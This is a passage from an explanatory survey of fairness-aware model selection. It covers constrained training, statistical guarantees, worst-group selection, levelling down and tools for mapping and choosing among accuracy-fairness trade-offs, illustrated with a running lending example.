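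They compared the method with three earlier ones on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people each. It matched or beat the others within statistical uncertainty, and in most cases it greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy. The exception was a Dutch census dataset, which had the largest relative increase in error. Jung and colleagues, however, report that on complex image and language tasks, training under constraints and a related approach failed to find a model within the limit, and that repeatedly retraining the model takes a great deal of computation.

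A model that meets the limit on the training data may still break it on new data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, address this by splitting the training data in two. Their algorithm fits the model's parameters on one half and adjusts the penalties for breaking the limits on the other. A complex model can memorise the first half, but the second half influences it only through a few penalties, one for each limit. For the theoretical versions of the algorithm, they prove a bound on how much worse the violations can be on new data than on the second half. The bound depends on the number of limits and the amount of data, but not on the model's complexity.

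The table shows test results for a simplified version without that proof, averaged over 100 runs. The violation is the amount by which the model breaks the limit it meets least well, so a negative number means that it met every limit by some margin.

| Dataset | Error, shared data | Error, separate data | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities | 17.3% | 19.9% | 0.022 | −0.008 |
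| Matching business records | 22.2% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Income (Adult) | 15.6% | 16.9% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 35.3% | 37.8% | 0.038 | 0.004 |

Separate data reduced the violation on three of the four datasets and raised the error on the same three by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of that increase probably comes from fitting the parameters on half as much data. The neural networks in the last two rows were larger than necessary because Cotter and colleagues wanted models that overfit, so the benefit may be smaller for simpler models.

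The limit used on the income data is a version of the four-fifths rule, but it is easier to satisfy because it compares each group's rate with the overall rate instead of the highest group's. If a model accepts 50% of one group and 35% of another group of the same size, the lower rate is 82% of the overall rate but only 70% of the higher one.

### Selecting a model with a statistical guarantee

Separate data make a violation less likely without saying how likely it still is. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose algorithms that control this probability. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of unfairness, a limit and a tolerance $\delta$, such as 0.05. The algorithm must then have a probability of at most $\delta$ of returning a model that breaks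 the limit. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test in the next step.
3. Use the second part for a safety test, which calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues tried this on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting from entrance exam scores whether each student's grade average would exceed 3.0. They imposed five definitions of fairness between men and women in turn, with $\delta = 0.05$, and repeated each experiment 250 times with different amounts of data. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably stayed within all five limits. Fairlearn and another method designed for fairness each exceeded at least one. The Seldonian algorithms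 often returned no solution when data were scarce, but with a reasonable amount they returned models without a significant loss of accuracy.

For the lending models, a simple safety test adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured gap to get a one-sided 95% upper bound. The lender requires this bound to be below 0.10.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Measured gap | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
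| A | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.241 | fails |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.159 | fails |
| C | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.101 | fails |
| D | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.132 | fails |
| E | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.074 | passes |

C fails by less than 0.001, and only E passes. The test relies on the normal approximation, so Thomas and colleagues would call it quasi-Seldonian. A stricter test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, gives E an upper bound of about 0.15, so no candidate passes.

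The table also reports tests of five candidates, whereas the Seldonian algorithm tests only one. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a model that breaks the limit, so the chance of at least one such mistake can reach 25%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the candidates. E would then have to pass at the 1% level, and it narrowly fails, because a model with a true gap of exactly 0.10 would show a gap of 0.01 or less 1.03% of the time.

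Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues offer a less wasteful correction in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022). Like the Seldonian method, Pareto testing splits the held-out data in two. The lender uses the first part to find the frontier and rank its models by how clearly they appear to meet the limit. The lender then tests them in that order on the second part, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Of the models that passed, the lender chooses the one that does best on the other measure. If the first model fails, the lender gets no model.

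Each test can safely use the full 5% because the order is fixed. A model that truly breaks the limit can be accepted only if the first such model in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. If separate data gave the order E, C, B, A, then E would pass, C would fail, and the lender would deploy E. The method also handles several limits at once, such as a maximum gap and an accuracy floor, by requiring a model to pass the test for every limit.

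Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used the method to speed up a language model on five text classification tasks, choosing among 6,480 settings to minimise computation while limiting the loss of accuracy. Pareto testing reduced computation the most among the methods with a guarantee. In the task for which they report violations in detail, picking the setting that used the least computation while meeting the limit on the calibration data broke the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time. They didn't test the method on gaps between groups, but in one further experiment they also limited the loss of accuracy for the worst-served class of texts, which is closer to a fairness limit. Limiting a gap between groups would require a valid test for the difference between two rates, but the rest of the procedure would stay the same. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple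 Sound Source Localization* (2026) has since applied Pareto testing to systems that locate several sound sources.

### Objections to limits

Critics object that the limit is usually arbitrary and that a small change in it can change which model is selected. Lowering the maximum gap from 0.10 to 0.09 replaces B with C and lowers accuracy by three points. B's gap is exactly 0.10, so rejecting one more creditworthy applicant from group 2 would have raised it to 0.105, and the lender would have deployed C. The same problem affects research, where loosening the accuracy floor changed the winning method in the comparison by Han and colleagues.

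Defenders of limits can reply that weighted sums have the same problem, and that developers who set a limit at least state their value judgement in terms that outsiders can dispute. This reply is good when the number has a source outside the project, but weaker when the developer picks it after seeing the candidates, because almost any model on the frontier wins under some limit. Declaring the limit in advance prevents this, and reporting which model would win under nearby limits shows readers how much the choice depends on the exact figure.

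A guarantee avoids the sudden switch, but requiring the upper bound to be below 0.10 moves the lender from B to E and lowers accuracy by seven points. Much of this loss reflects a shortage of data. C would pass with seven more creditworthy applicants from group 2 if the measured rates stayed the same. A tighter limit can require far more data. To show that C's gap is below 0.05, the lender would need about 7,400 creditworthy applicants from group 2 and four times as many from group 1. Splitting the data makes the shortage worse. If the lender used half of the current 1,000 applicants to order the candidates and got the same rates in the other half, E's upper bound would rise to just over 0.10 and no model would pass.

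Defenders regard "no solution found" as useful because the lender learns that the data cannot support the promise. The lender can then collect more data, relax the limit openly or have people keep making the decision. This seems right for high-stakes decisions, but it helps less when the lender already uses a model worse than any of the candidates, because that model stays in place if no candidate is chosen.

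The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a model that breaks the limit, and runs that return no model count as successes. If the procedure returned a model in only 10% of runs, half of those models could break the limit without violating a 95% guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the sample, so it no longer applies if the population changes.

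Finally, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee covers only the measures the user thought to limit. A lender who limits only the gap gets E, which rejects 88 more creditworthy applicants than C in group 1 and 16 more in group 2. Adding a minimum TPR of 0.65 for each group would exclude E, leaving no candidate that meets both requirements.

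## Choosing the model that serves the worst-off group best

A lender who picks the smallest gap gets candidate E, the earlier example of levelling down. Some critics conclude that the gap is the wrong target, because a model can close it by harming everyone. They would choose the model under which the worst-served group does best:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\ \min_{s}\ U_s(h),$$

where $h$ ranges over the candidates and $U_s(h)$ is the model's performance for group $s$. The motive comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. On this view, a gap matters less than how badly the worst-off group is doing.

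In the running example, group 2 is worse served under every candidate. Its TPR is highest under B, at 0.69, and lowest under E, so the rule picks B.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) make the case in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* with an imaginary cancer screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, until the extra false alarms outweigh the benefit. If a gap remains, the developer can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, which misses more of their cancers and helps no Black patient. That last step improves a model's score under a rule that selects for the smallest gap, but not under one that selects for the best result in the worst-off group.

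Ordinary model selection can also lower one group's rate without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model with nearly equal rates. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about loses the least accuracy, and both groups contain such cases, so the most accurate way to equalize the rates is to raise one group's part of the way and lower the other's to meet it. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. In the lending example, only B would meet a minimum TPR of 0.68.

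### Staying on the frontier between groups

The formula above rates two models equally if they tie on the worst-off group. A model that matched B's 0.69 in group 2 but reached only 0.75 in group 1 would therefore tie with B, even though its lower rate in group 1 benefits nobody. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) avoids this by considering only models on the frontier between groups, where no group can do better without another doing worse, and choosing the one with the best result for the worst-served group.

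They show that with two groups, this model also has the smallest gap on the frontier. The same holds in the lending example, where only A and B are on the frontier and B has the smaller gap. Choosing by the gap goes wrong when the candidates include models off the frontier, such as E. With three or more groups, minimizing the gap can conflict with serving the worst-off group best, even on the frontier. A model can have a smaller gap because its best-served and worst-served groups both do worse, and still be on the frontier because a third group does better.

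Zong and colleagues also adapt DTO to this setting. Their ideal point combines the best AUC any candidate reaches for each group, and the rule picks the model closest to that point. With TPR in place of AUC, the ideal point for the lending models is 0.80 for group 1 and 0.69 for group 2. B is 0.01 from this point and A is 0.07 from it, so this rule also picks B.

### How often fairness methods level down

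*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested fairness methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups. Every existing method tested lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gaps shrank because the better-served group lost more.

They explain that a large image network makes almost no errors on its training images, so the gap in errors between groups is close to zero during training and a fairness penalty has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears on new images, where it depends on how well the network generalises to each group. Anything that makes the network worse overall can narrow this gap.

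Zietlow and colleagues had more success with synthetic training images, adding more for whichever group was doing worst. With four groups, defined by sex and true label, and 160,000 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. With two groups and 10,000 images, worst-group accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 85.9%, and the equal opportunity gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who chose the model with the smaller gap would have rejected this one.

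Results differ for data in tables, such as income or credit records. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods to 32 tasks with two groups each, which gave 256 comparisons with an ordinary model. The disadvantaged group's TPR rose significantly in 55% of them and fell in 4%, while the advantaged group's fell in 51% and rose in 7%. This is mostly a transfer between groups, which someone who cares about the worst-off could accept. One method, which gives under-represented groups more weight in training, reversed the groups' order on average, raising the disadvantaged group's TPR from 0.605 to 0.661 and lowering the advantaged group's from 0.704 to 0.646.

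Some of the advantaged group's losses were probably avoidable. When Chen and colleagues applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone, that group still gained, the advantaged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same. The share of positive decisions rose by only 0.01 compared with applying the method to everyone.

Levelling down does occur on tabular data with some methods. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several methods on US census data. One sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise both true and false positive rates. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points overall and by 13.3 points for the worst-off group by race and sex. The equalised rates can be no better than the model can achieve for the group it predicts worst, so predictions for the other groups have to get worse. A sensible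 selection rule would have rejected most of these models, though, because only 1.7% of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy.

Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing to make their audience more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports experiments with real ads in which the change improved the agreed fairness measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement's measures did not guard against this drop in reach.

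### What MEDFAIR found

MEDFAIR, the medical imaging benchmark by Zong and colleagues, is the most direct test of worst-group selection. It covers ten datasets, from small sets of brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays, with groups defined by age, sex, race or skin type. It compares eleven algorithms (ordinary training and ten alternatives) and three selection rules.

The comparison of the rules used ordinary training and varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table gives each rule's average rank over 18 combinations of dataset and group attribute, where 1 is best.

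| Selection rule | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall performance | 2.53 | 2.29 | 1.56 |
| Smallest DTO | 1.93 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Minimax Pareto | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.29 |

The minimax rule was significantly better than the overall-performance rule for the worst group, and not significantly worse on overall AUC. It raised worst-group AUC in 14 of the 18 cases, by about one point on average across all 18, and lowered overall AUC by about half a point. (These averages are rough. Two unrelated datasets have identical figures in one part of the published results, which looks like a copying error.)

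The average combines very different results from large and small datasets. On the five datasets with more than 8,000 images, the change in worst-group AUC ranged from −1.0 to +1.5 points. On the four with 550 scans or fewer, it ranged from −6.8 to +8.0. The largest gain came from a set of about 300 lung scans, with patients grouped by age. A tenth of those scans went into the validation set, so it would have contained about eight from patients over 60. Swings that large in both directions look more like noise than an effect of the rule. The larger datasets are a better guide, and their results suggest a small benefit that requires no extra training.

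Zong and colleagues then used the minimax rule to select models from all eleven algorithms. None was significantly better than ordinary training on worst-group AUC, the AUC gap or overall AUC. The same was true when they tested the models on chest X-rays from another source or on brain scans from a different type of scanner.

The debiasing algorithms may still be useful despite this result. Each targets a particular source of bias, and real datasets often combine several. The comparison was also demanding because the models from ordinary training were selected with a fairness-aware rule. A debiasing method may look better against a baseline chosen only for overall accuracy.

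SWAD, which averages a model's parameters over many training steps and uses no group labels in training, ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUC. Zong and colleagues note that such methods can improve results for every group and still widen the gap between groups. A model that does this is fairer by the worst-group standard but less fair when judged by the gap.

### Minimising a gap without leaving the frontier

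A developer may want a small gap and also want to avoid levelling down. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, offer a training method for this called BADR. It is a bilevel method, meaning that it solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\mu}\ \text{unfairness}(w_\mu), \qquad w_\mu = \arg\min_{w} \sum_a \mu_a F_a(w).$$

Here $F_a(w)$ is the average loss for group $a$ under a model with parameters $w$, and the weights $\mu_a$ add up to 1. The inner problem trains a model for given group weights. Under suitable conditions, every such model is on the frontier between groups. The outer problem adjusts the weights to optimize the chosen fairness measure. Ordinary fairness penalties don't guarantee a model on the frontier. Tanji and colleagues show them producing models well off it in three examples with employment data.

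BADR was compared with minimax training, which minimises the worst group's loss, and with three other ways of weighting the groups. On 102 classification datasets, BADR and minimax training had the same average test accuracy, 76.3%. BADR's score for individual unfairness (different treatment of similar people) was 0.295, against 0.337 for minimax training. On 40 regression runs, BADR's demographic parity score was 0.87 against 1.07, with slightly larger prediction errors.

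BADR scored best on the measure it was trained to improve, which is not the same as serving the worst-off group best. The guarantee requires strongly convex losses, which suits logistic regression but not deep networks, and it covers only losses on the training data. Tanji and colleagues leave open how far a gain on the training frontier carries over to new data.

### Objections to the worst-group rule

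The worst-group rule can leave a large gap between groups, such as B's gap of 0.10. Creditworthy applicants from group 2 may reasonably object to being rejected more often than those from group 1, even if no available model would treat group 2 better. Zong and colleagues suggest that how much the gap matters depends on the decision. In diagnosis, one patient's correct result takes nothing from another, so the worst-group rule fits well. When a hospital allocates scarce intensive care beds, giving a bed to one patient denies it to another, so the gap deserves more weight. Where lending falls between these cases depends on whether the lender has a fixed amount to lend.

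The rule also gives the worst-off group absolute priority. If B's TPR in group 1 were 0.71 instead of 0.79, the rule would still select B over A, although B would reject 72 more creditworthy applicants in group 1 to accept 14 more in group 2. DTO would switch to A, whose distance would be 0.07, compared with 0.09 for B. Developers who find the strict rule too extreme can use DTO, add an accuracy floor, or average over several of the worst-served groups.

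The choice of performance measure also matters. As Zietlow and colleagues point out, a model that accepts everyone has a perfect TPR in every group. A lender who maximised worst-group TPR over a wide enough range of models would therefore lend to people who cannot repay. Zietlow and colleagues recommend worst-group accuracy, which counts both kinds of error. In the lending example, the accuracy column gives some protection, since B is only one point less accurate than A.

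Xu and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on which models the developer happened to train. That is true of every rule that picks from a list, but this rule is less sensitive to the list than some. Deleting a losing candidate never changes its choice, whereas deleting E changed the choice under rescaled DTO.

In practice, the worst-off group is often the smallest, so its results are the noisiest. B leads C in group 2 by only four applicants. With many groups, it may also be unclear which one is worst off. When Tomar reran ordinary training with a new seed and a new sample of the data, the worst-off group by race and sex changed in 58% of comparisons.

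Finally, developers need to know who belongs to which group to use the rule, and many don't. These group labels seem to matter less in training than in validation. When Tomar hid some or all of them from training but kept them for selection, the chosen method changed in 37% of comparisons. By comparison, rerunning the whole process with every label available changed it in 54%. Saving scarce labels for validation therefore seems sensible.

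Without group labels, a developer can apply the same rule to outcomes, as Martinez and colleagues suggest for training on unbalanced data. The lender would measure accuracy separately for applicants who would repay and those who would not, then choose the model for which the lower of the two accuracies is highest. This would help group 2 only if the errors it reduces fall mainly on group 2, which the lender could not check without group labels.

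## Showing the whole frontier and letting people choose

Each rule so far turns a value judgement into a formula, as a weight, a limit or priority for the worst-off group. Some researchers think no formula should settle a question of values. They think engineers should find out which combinations of accuracy and fairness are possible, and someone accountable for the decisions should pick one. Valdivia et al. (2021) object that training with a fixed fairness constraint prevents decision makers from seeing the range of models they could have had.

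For the lending models, the engineers might hand over the table below. It leaves out D, because C dominates it, and shows how many creditworthy applicants each model rejects.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Gap | Rejected, group 1 (of 800) | Rejected, group 2 (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.18 | 160 | 76 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 168 | 62 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.04 | 232 | 66 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.01 | 320 | 82 |

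C rejects more creditworthy applicants than B in both groups, 64 more in group 1 and 4 more in group 2. A plot of accuracy against the gap does not show these counts, and on it C looks like a reasonable compromise between B and E. A person who sees the counts may decide that C's smaller gap is not worth having, even if they earlier favoured a rule that selects C.

### The case against fixing a limit first

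In *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models*, La Cava (2023) argues that developers cannot sensibly fix a fairness cut-off before they know how much it will raise the overall error. Keeping the difference in error rates between groups to 1% might raise the overall error by 1% on one dataset and by 50% on another, and a developer who would accept the first increase might refuse the second. La Cava therefore recommends producing the frontier and choosing from it.

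The trade-off between accuracy and fairness varies between datasets. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) estimated the frontier for four of them. A fairness gap near zero was much easier to reach on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, than on the COMPAS reoffending data. On the CelebA photographs, the demographic parity gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%, while on the income and reoffending data it rose gradually.

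La Cava's argument is strongest against limits that developers invent themselves. It is weaker when the limit comes from the law, or from a belief that a gap above a certain size wrongs people, whatever it takes to close it. If no useful model meets such a limit, the lender should not use a model. The argument also conflicts with the earlier advice to declare limits in advance. A lender can still follow both by mapping the frontier on one sample, declaring a limit, and then testing the chosen model on fresh data.

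### Ways to find the frontier

Grid search is the simplest method. It trains a model for every combination of listed hyperparameter settings, and the developer then discards the dominated models. *FairPilot* (Di Carlo, Nezami and colleagues, 2023) used it on models that predict which US students will earn a bachelor's degree. It tried 1,338 combinations across four kinds of model and trained each one on ten different splits of the data. Every extra hyperparameter multiplies the number of combinations, so grid search soon takes too much computation for large models.

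Random search tries settings drawn at random, while Bayesian search uses the results so far to predict which setting would improve the frontier most. Schmucker, Donini and colleagues compared the two on the income and reoffending data in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness*. After 80 settings, random search had found frontiers of nearly the same quality as those from the Bayesian methods, which take far longer to choose each setting.

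Schmucker and colleagues then combined random search with Hyperband, which stops unpromising settings early. Hyperband needs a single score to decide what to stop, so they scored each setting with 100 random weightings of the two measures and kept its best score. With a plain weighted sum, keeping the best score favours settings that do very well on one measure, however badly they do on the other. The resulting frontiers were still denser and covered more area than those from the Bayesian methods, and the search was about ten times as fast.

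Searching for the whole frontier did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. With a parity gap of at most 0.10 on the income data, the best model from the Hyperband search had an error of 15.9%, against 16.0% for a search that used the limit from the start. (These are validation errors, so both are probably a little too low.) If the developer later lowers the limit to 0.05, they can choose from the models already on the frontier without training again.

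Evolutionary search starts with a population of settings, keeps those on or near the frontier and far apart from one another, and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. La Cava's version evolves training-example weights instead of hyperparameters. To avoid searching for thousands of separate weights, it evolves a small model that calculates them from attributes such as race and gender.

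Taufiq and colleagues train one network for the whole frontier instead of many separate models. They make $\lambda$, the weight on unfairness in penalised training, an extra input to the network. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a value of $\lambda$ and adjusts the network to minimise the penalised loss for that value. The developer can then set $\lambda$ to any value and get a model for that trade-off without further training. In theory, a large enough network does as well as separately trained models, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Only about 2% of the separately trained models fell in the region that Taufiq and colleagues call suboptimal, and almost none did better than the estimated range for the best achievable trade-off.

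The costs below come from different tasks and machines, so only the figures within one study are comparable.

| Method | Study | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | Di Carlo and colleagues | 13,380 training runs |
| Random search | Schmucker and colleagues | 0.01 seconds to choose each setting, plus training |
| Advanced Bayesian search | Schmucker and colleagues | 19 to 802 seconds to choose each setting, plus training |
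| Separate network for each trade-off | Taufiq and colleagues | 40 networks at about 100 minutes each |
| One network for all trade-offs | Taufiq and colleagues | About 105 minutes in total |

The times for random and Bayesian search come from artificial test functions, not from the fairness data. The single network needs by far the least compute to produce a smooth curve for a large model, but it varies only $\lambda$, while a hyperparameter search can also find a fairer model with a different structure.

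### Several fairness measures at once

To plot a frontier with one fairness measure, someone must first choose the measure. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) postpone that choice too in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*. Their method, ManyFairHPO, uses an evolutionary search to optimise predictive performance and four fairness measures together. Three of these compare groups: demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, which compares false positive rates as well as true positive rates. The fourth measures individual fairness, here by whether people with the same true outcome get the same decision.

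They tested it on five datasets with three kinds of model, trying 1,000 settings in each search and repeating each search ten times. The frontiers for performance and any single fairness measure were about as good as those from a search using only that fairness measure. One search can replace four, with about a quarter of the training.

To measure how far two fairness measures conflict, Robertson and colleagues calculate what they call contrast:

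$$C(i,j) = H_j(\text{search for } j) - H_j(\text{search for } i).$$

Here $H_j$ is the hypervolume, the area that a frontier covers when the axes are performance and fairness measure $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The contrast is zero when searching for measure $i$ also finds the best models for measure $j$, and high when the search misses them.

The largest conflict they discuss on the Adult income data was between individual fairness and equal opportunity, at 0.337 for random forests (models that combine many decision trees). On the Law School data, the contrast between individual fairness and the three group measures ranged from 0.18 to 0.23, while the group measures hardly conflicted with one another. The conflict was also lopsided. Models chosen for individual fairness did badly on the group measures, while models chosen for the group measures did less badly on individual fairness,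 with a contrast of about 0.1. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

Not every contrast reflects a real feature of the data. On the reoffending data, the contrast was −0.171 because searching for demographic parity found better models for equal opportunity than searching for equal opportunity did. Robertson and colleagues attribute this to a single model that the other searches missed.

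The Law School case study shows how two invented parties would use the results. A university wants to keep high academic standards, and its diversity committee wants to admit more students from under-represented groups. They first agree on weights of 0.5 each for performance and demographic parity. Then they compare two models with similar error rates, one chosen for individual fairness and one for demographic parity. The second narrows the gap in acceptance rates between White and Black applicants from 23 to 18 points, but it also accepts more unqualified Black applicants.

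The two parties worry that these students might struggle and so reinforce the belief that their group is less qualified. They change the weights to 0.5 for performance, 0.2 for demographic parity and 0.3 for individual fairness, and the program selects the frontier model with the best weighted sum. The evidence for such a large change looks weak, because the second model's acceptance rate for Black applicants was only five points higher, and qualified applicants accounted for three of those points.

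### Helping people read the frontier

A frontier with five measures and hundreds of models is hard to take in, so FairPilot, the tool by Di Carlo and colleagues, draws it as an interactive map. The user picks the kinds of model, the settings to try and the fairness measures, and can point at any model to see its settings and results. Di Carlo and colleagues argue that a data scientist is unlikely to find one formula that combines the definitions of fairness, because there are more than 21 and their relations differ between datasets. In their student example, moving along the frontier for decision trees improved equal opportunity by 7% and lowered accuracy by 3%.

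A published frontier can mislead people if it contains mistakes. Di Carlo and colleagues print a sample table of eight decision trees that are supposed to be on the frontier for accuracy and predictive parity. The last tree has both the highest accuracy (0.752) and the highest parity score (0.865), so it dominates the other seven if higher scores are fairer. If lower scores are fairer, several of the eight are still dominated. A user who trusted the table would consider trees that no one should choose.

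*Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of options by clustering models that work in similar ways. The method calculates how much each feature, such as education or marital status, influences each model's predictions. It then clusters the models by these profiles, using a similarity measure adjusted to place models with similar trade-offs close together. On the income data, 200 decision trees formed five clusters. The fairness score below is the worst result for any race, gender or age group, and 1 is best.

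| Group of models | Number | Average AUC | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0.549 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 36 | 0.765 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.889 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.894 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 54 | 0.896 | 0.195 |

The profiles show that models in group 0 are fair because they ignore nearly all the features and give almost everyone the same prediction. Models in group 4 use gender and age directly, which a lender might have to rule out for legal reasons. Moving from group 4 to group 2 more than doubles the fairness score and lowers the AUC by less than 0.01, but moving on to group 1 lowers the AUC by another 0.12. The groups line up neatly along the frontier partly because the similarity measure is designed to separate models with different trade-offs.

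### Asking people what they prefer

Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, propose a way to turn a policy maker's preferences into weights. Their example is a lending model that uses data on 1,000 people in Germany and should be fair to applicants under 26. The policy maker first sees plots of profit and two fairness measures for thousands of pairs of decision thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for each age group. One fairness measure is the demographic parity gap, and the other combines the gaps in false and true positive rates. Models that fail the four-fifths rule in either direction are excluded throughout.

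The policy maker then answers three questions, each comparing two of the measures. One asks, for instance, whether $100 more profit per applicant matters more than a parity gap that is 0.1 smaller, and by how much on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose the policy maker rates profit and parity as equally important, and each as twice as important as the error-rate gap. The answers form a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

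The weights are the matrix's main eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the answers contradict one another too much, the program prompts for new ones. Zhang and colleagues prefer paired questions because Bottomley and Doyle found that people's answers are unreliable when they score the importance of each measure directly.

A search then finds the thresholds with the best weighted score. The table shows the results for four sets of preferences, giving the size of each gap regardless of which group it favours.

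| Preference | Profit per applicant | Parity gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly profit | $130 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Mostly parity | $40 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mostly equal error rates | −$250 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Balanced, as above | $110 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The balanced model keeps most of the profit and nearly closes the parity gap, but its error-rate gap is larger than that of the model chosen mostly for profit. These differences are also small given the size of the test set. It has 200 people, about 38 of whom would be under 26, so a 0.05 change in the parity gap corresponds to about two young applicants.

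Zhang and colleagues wrote the four sets of preferences themselves and left user testing to later work. They expected people to find the fairness measures hard to understand and the comparisons difficult. They suggest that people could instead choose between pairs of complete options. In the lending example, someone who prefers B to both A and C shows that their weight on accuracy lies between 0.67 and 0.89, without having to name a number.

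Kitharidis and colleagues also leave user studies to later work, and neither the ManyFairHPO nor the FairPilot paper reports any. These four papers show that the tools can produce a wide range of models and weights, but not that people make better choices with them.

### Who should choose

Zhang and colleagues use bail decisions to show why the choice of decision maker matters. A defendant may think a system is fair if it does not wrongly deny bail, while a judge may care most about not releasing people who will reoffend or flee. Society may be more concerned about bias against disadvantaged groups. Each could pick a different point on the same frontier.

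One option is to combine their preferences, which Zhang and colleagues say their method allows. If a lender's manager gave accuracy a weight of 0.9 and a representative of the applicants gave it 0.5, the manager would choose A and the representative would choose C. Their average weight, 0.7, selects B. That seems a sensible compromise, but it depends on whether the applicants have a representative and how many managers are included in the average. In the Law School case, the university and its committee choose the weights, and no applicant takes part.

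The usual proposal is that engineers produce the frontier and accountable managers choose from it. This assumes that producing the frontier involves no value judgements. *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (Champion, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that assumption. It compares searches that use priorities, such as weights or limits, with searches that use none. Both reliably find frontier models. In one comparison on income data, the search without priorities did better in part of the frontier when the groups were men and women, and the search with priorities did better in part of it when the groups were defined by race.

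Wanting good trade-offs therefore isn't enough to decide which search to use, and Champion argues that the decision has to rest on other values. A search with priorities takes fewer resources when the developer wants only one model. A search without them gives a more detailed frontier, is better at finding models in dents and is easier to update with new data. An engineer who uses the search with priorities may never find candidate F from the earlier example, in which case the manager can't choose it.

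Drawing on work by Grant, Behrends and Basl, Champion also suggests that decision makers may have a duty to the people they decide about not to use a model that is less accurate than it could be at its level of fairness, or less fair than it could be at its level of accuracy. This duty would rule out D no matter who chooses, but it would not determine the choice among A, B, C and E.

Champion leaves open whether people should state their preferences before or after seeing the frontier. Those with clear requirements have good reason to state them first. Others can learn from the shape of the frontier, especially from a "knee", the point beyond which a small gain on one measure brings a large loss on the other. B is the clearest knee in the lending example, because gaining one more point of accuracy would widen the gap by eight points. But choosing the knee is itself a rule, and it doesn't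 account for how a wrongful rejection affects an applicant.

None of this establishes who has the right to choose. Applicants and regulators can hold a manager at the lender responsible, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to an engineer. But the manager has an interest in profit, so it seems reasonable to let the manager choose only if people outside the lender, including some who represent applicants, can see the options and the manager's reasons.

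### Anchoring and rationalisation

The way options are displayed and described may sway people's choices. Someone who tends to pick a middle option might choose B or C from the full frontier, but if the engineers left out E, C would become the extreme choice and B would look more moderate. Kitharidis and colleagues call group 1 "an ideal choice" for people who want substantial fairness without losing too much accuracy, and they suggest it for credit assessments. That is a value judgement by the tool's designers. Showing the same models on several sets of axes, with neutral names and counts of people affected, would probably help.

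A plot of single points also doesn't show how uncertain they are. A manager who sees B's gap as 0.10 may not realise that it could plausibly be 0.03 or 0.17. Taufiq and colleagues draw a band around their estimated frontier to show this uncertainty, but the band requires extra data held out from training.

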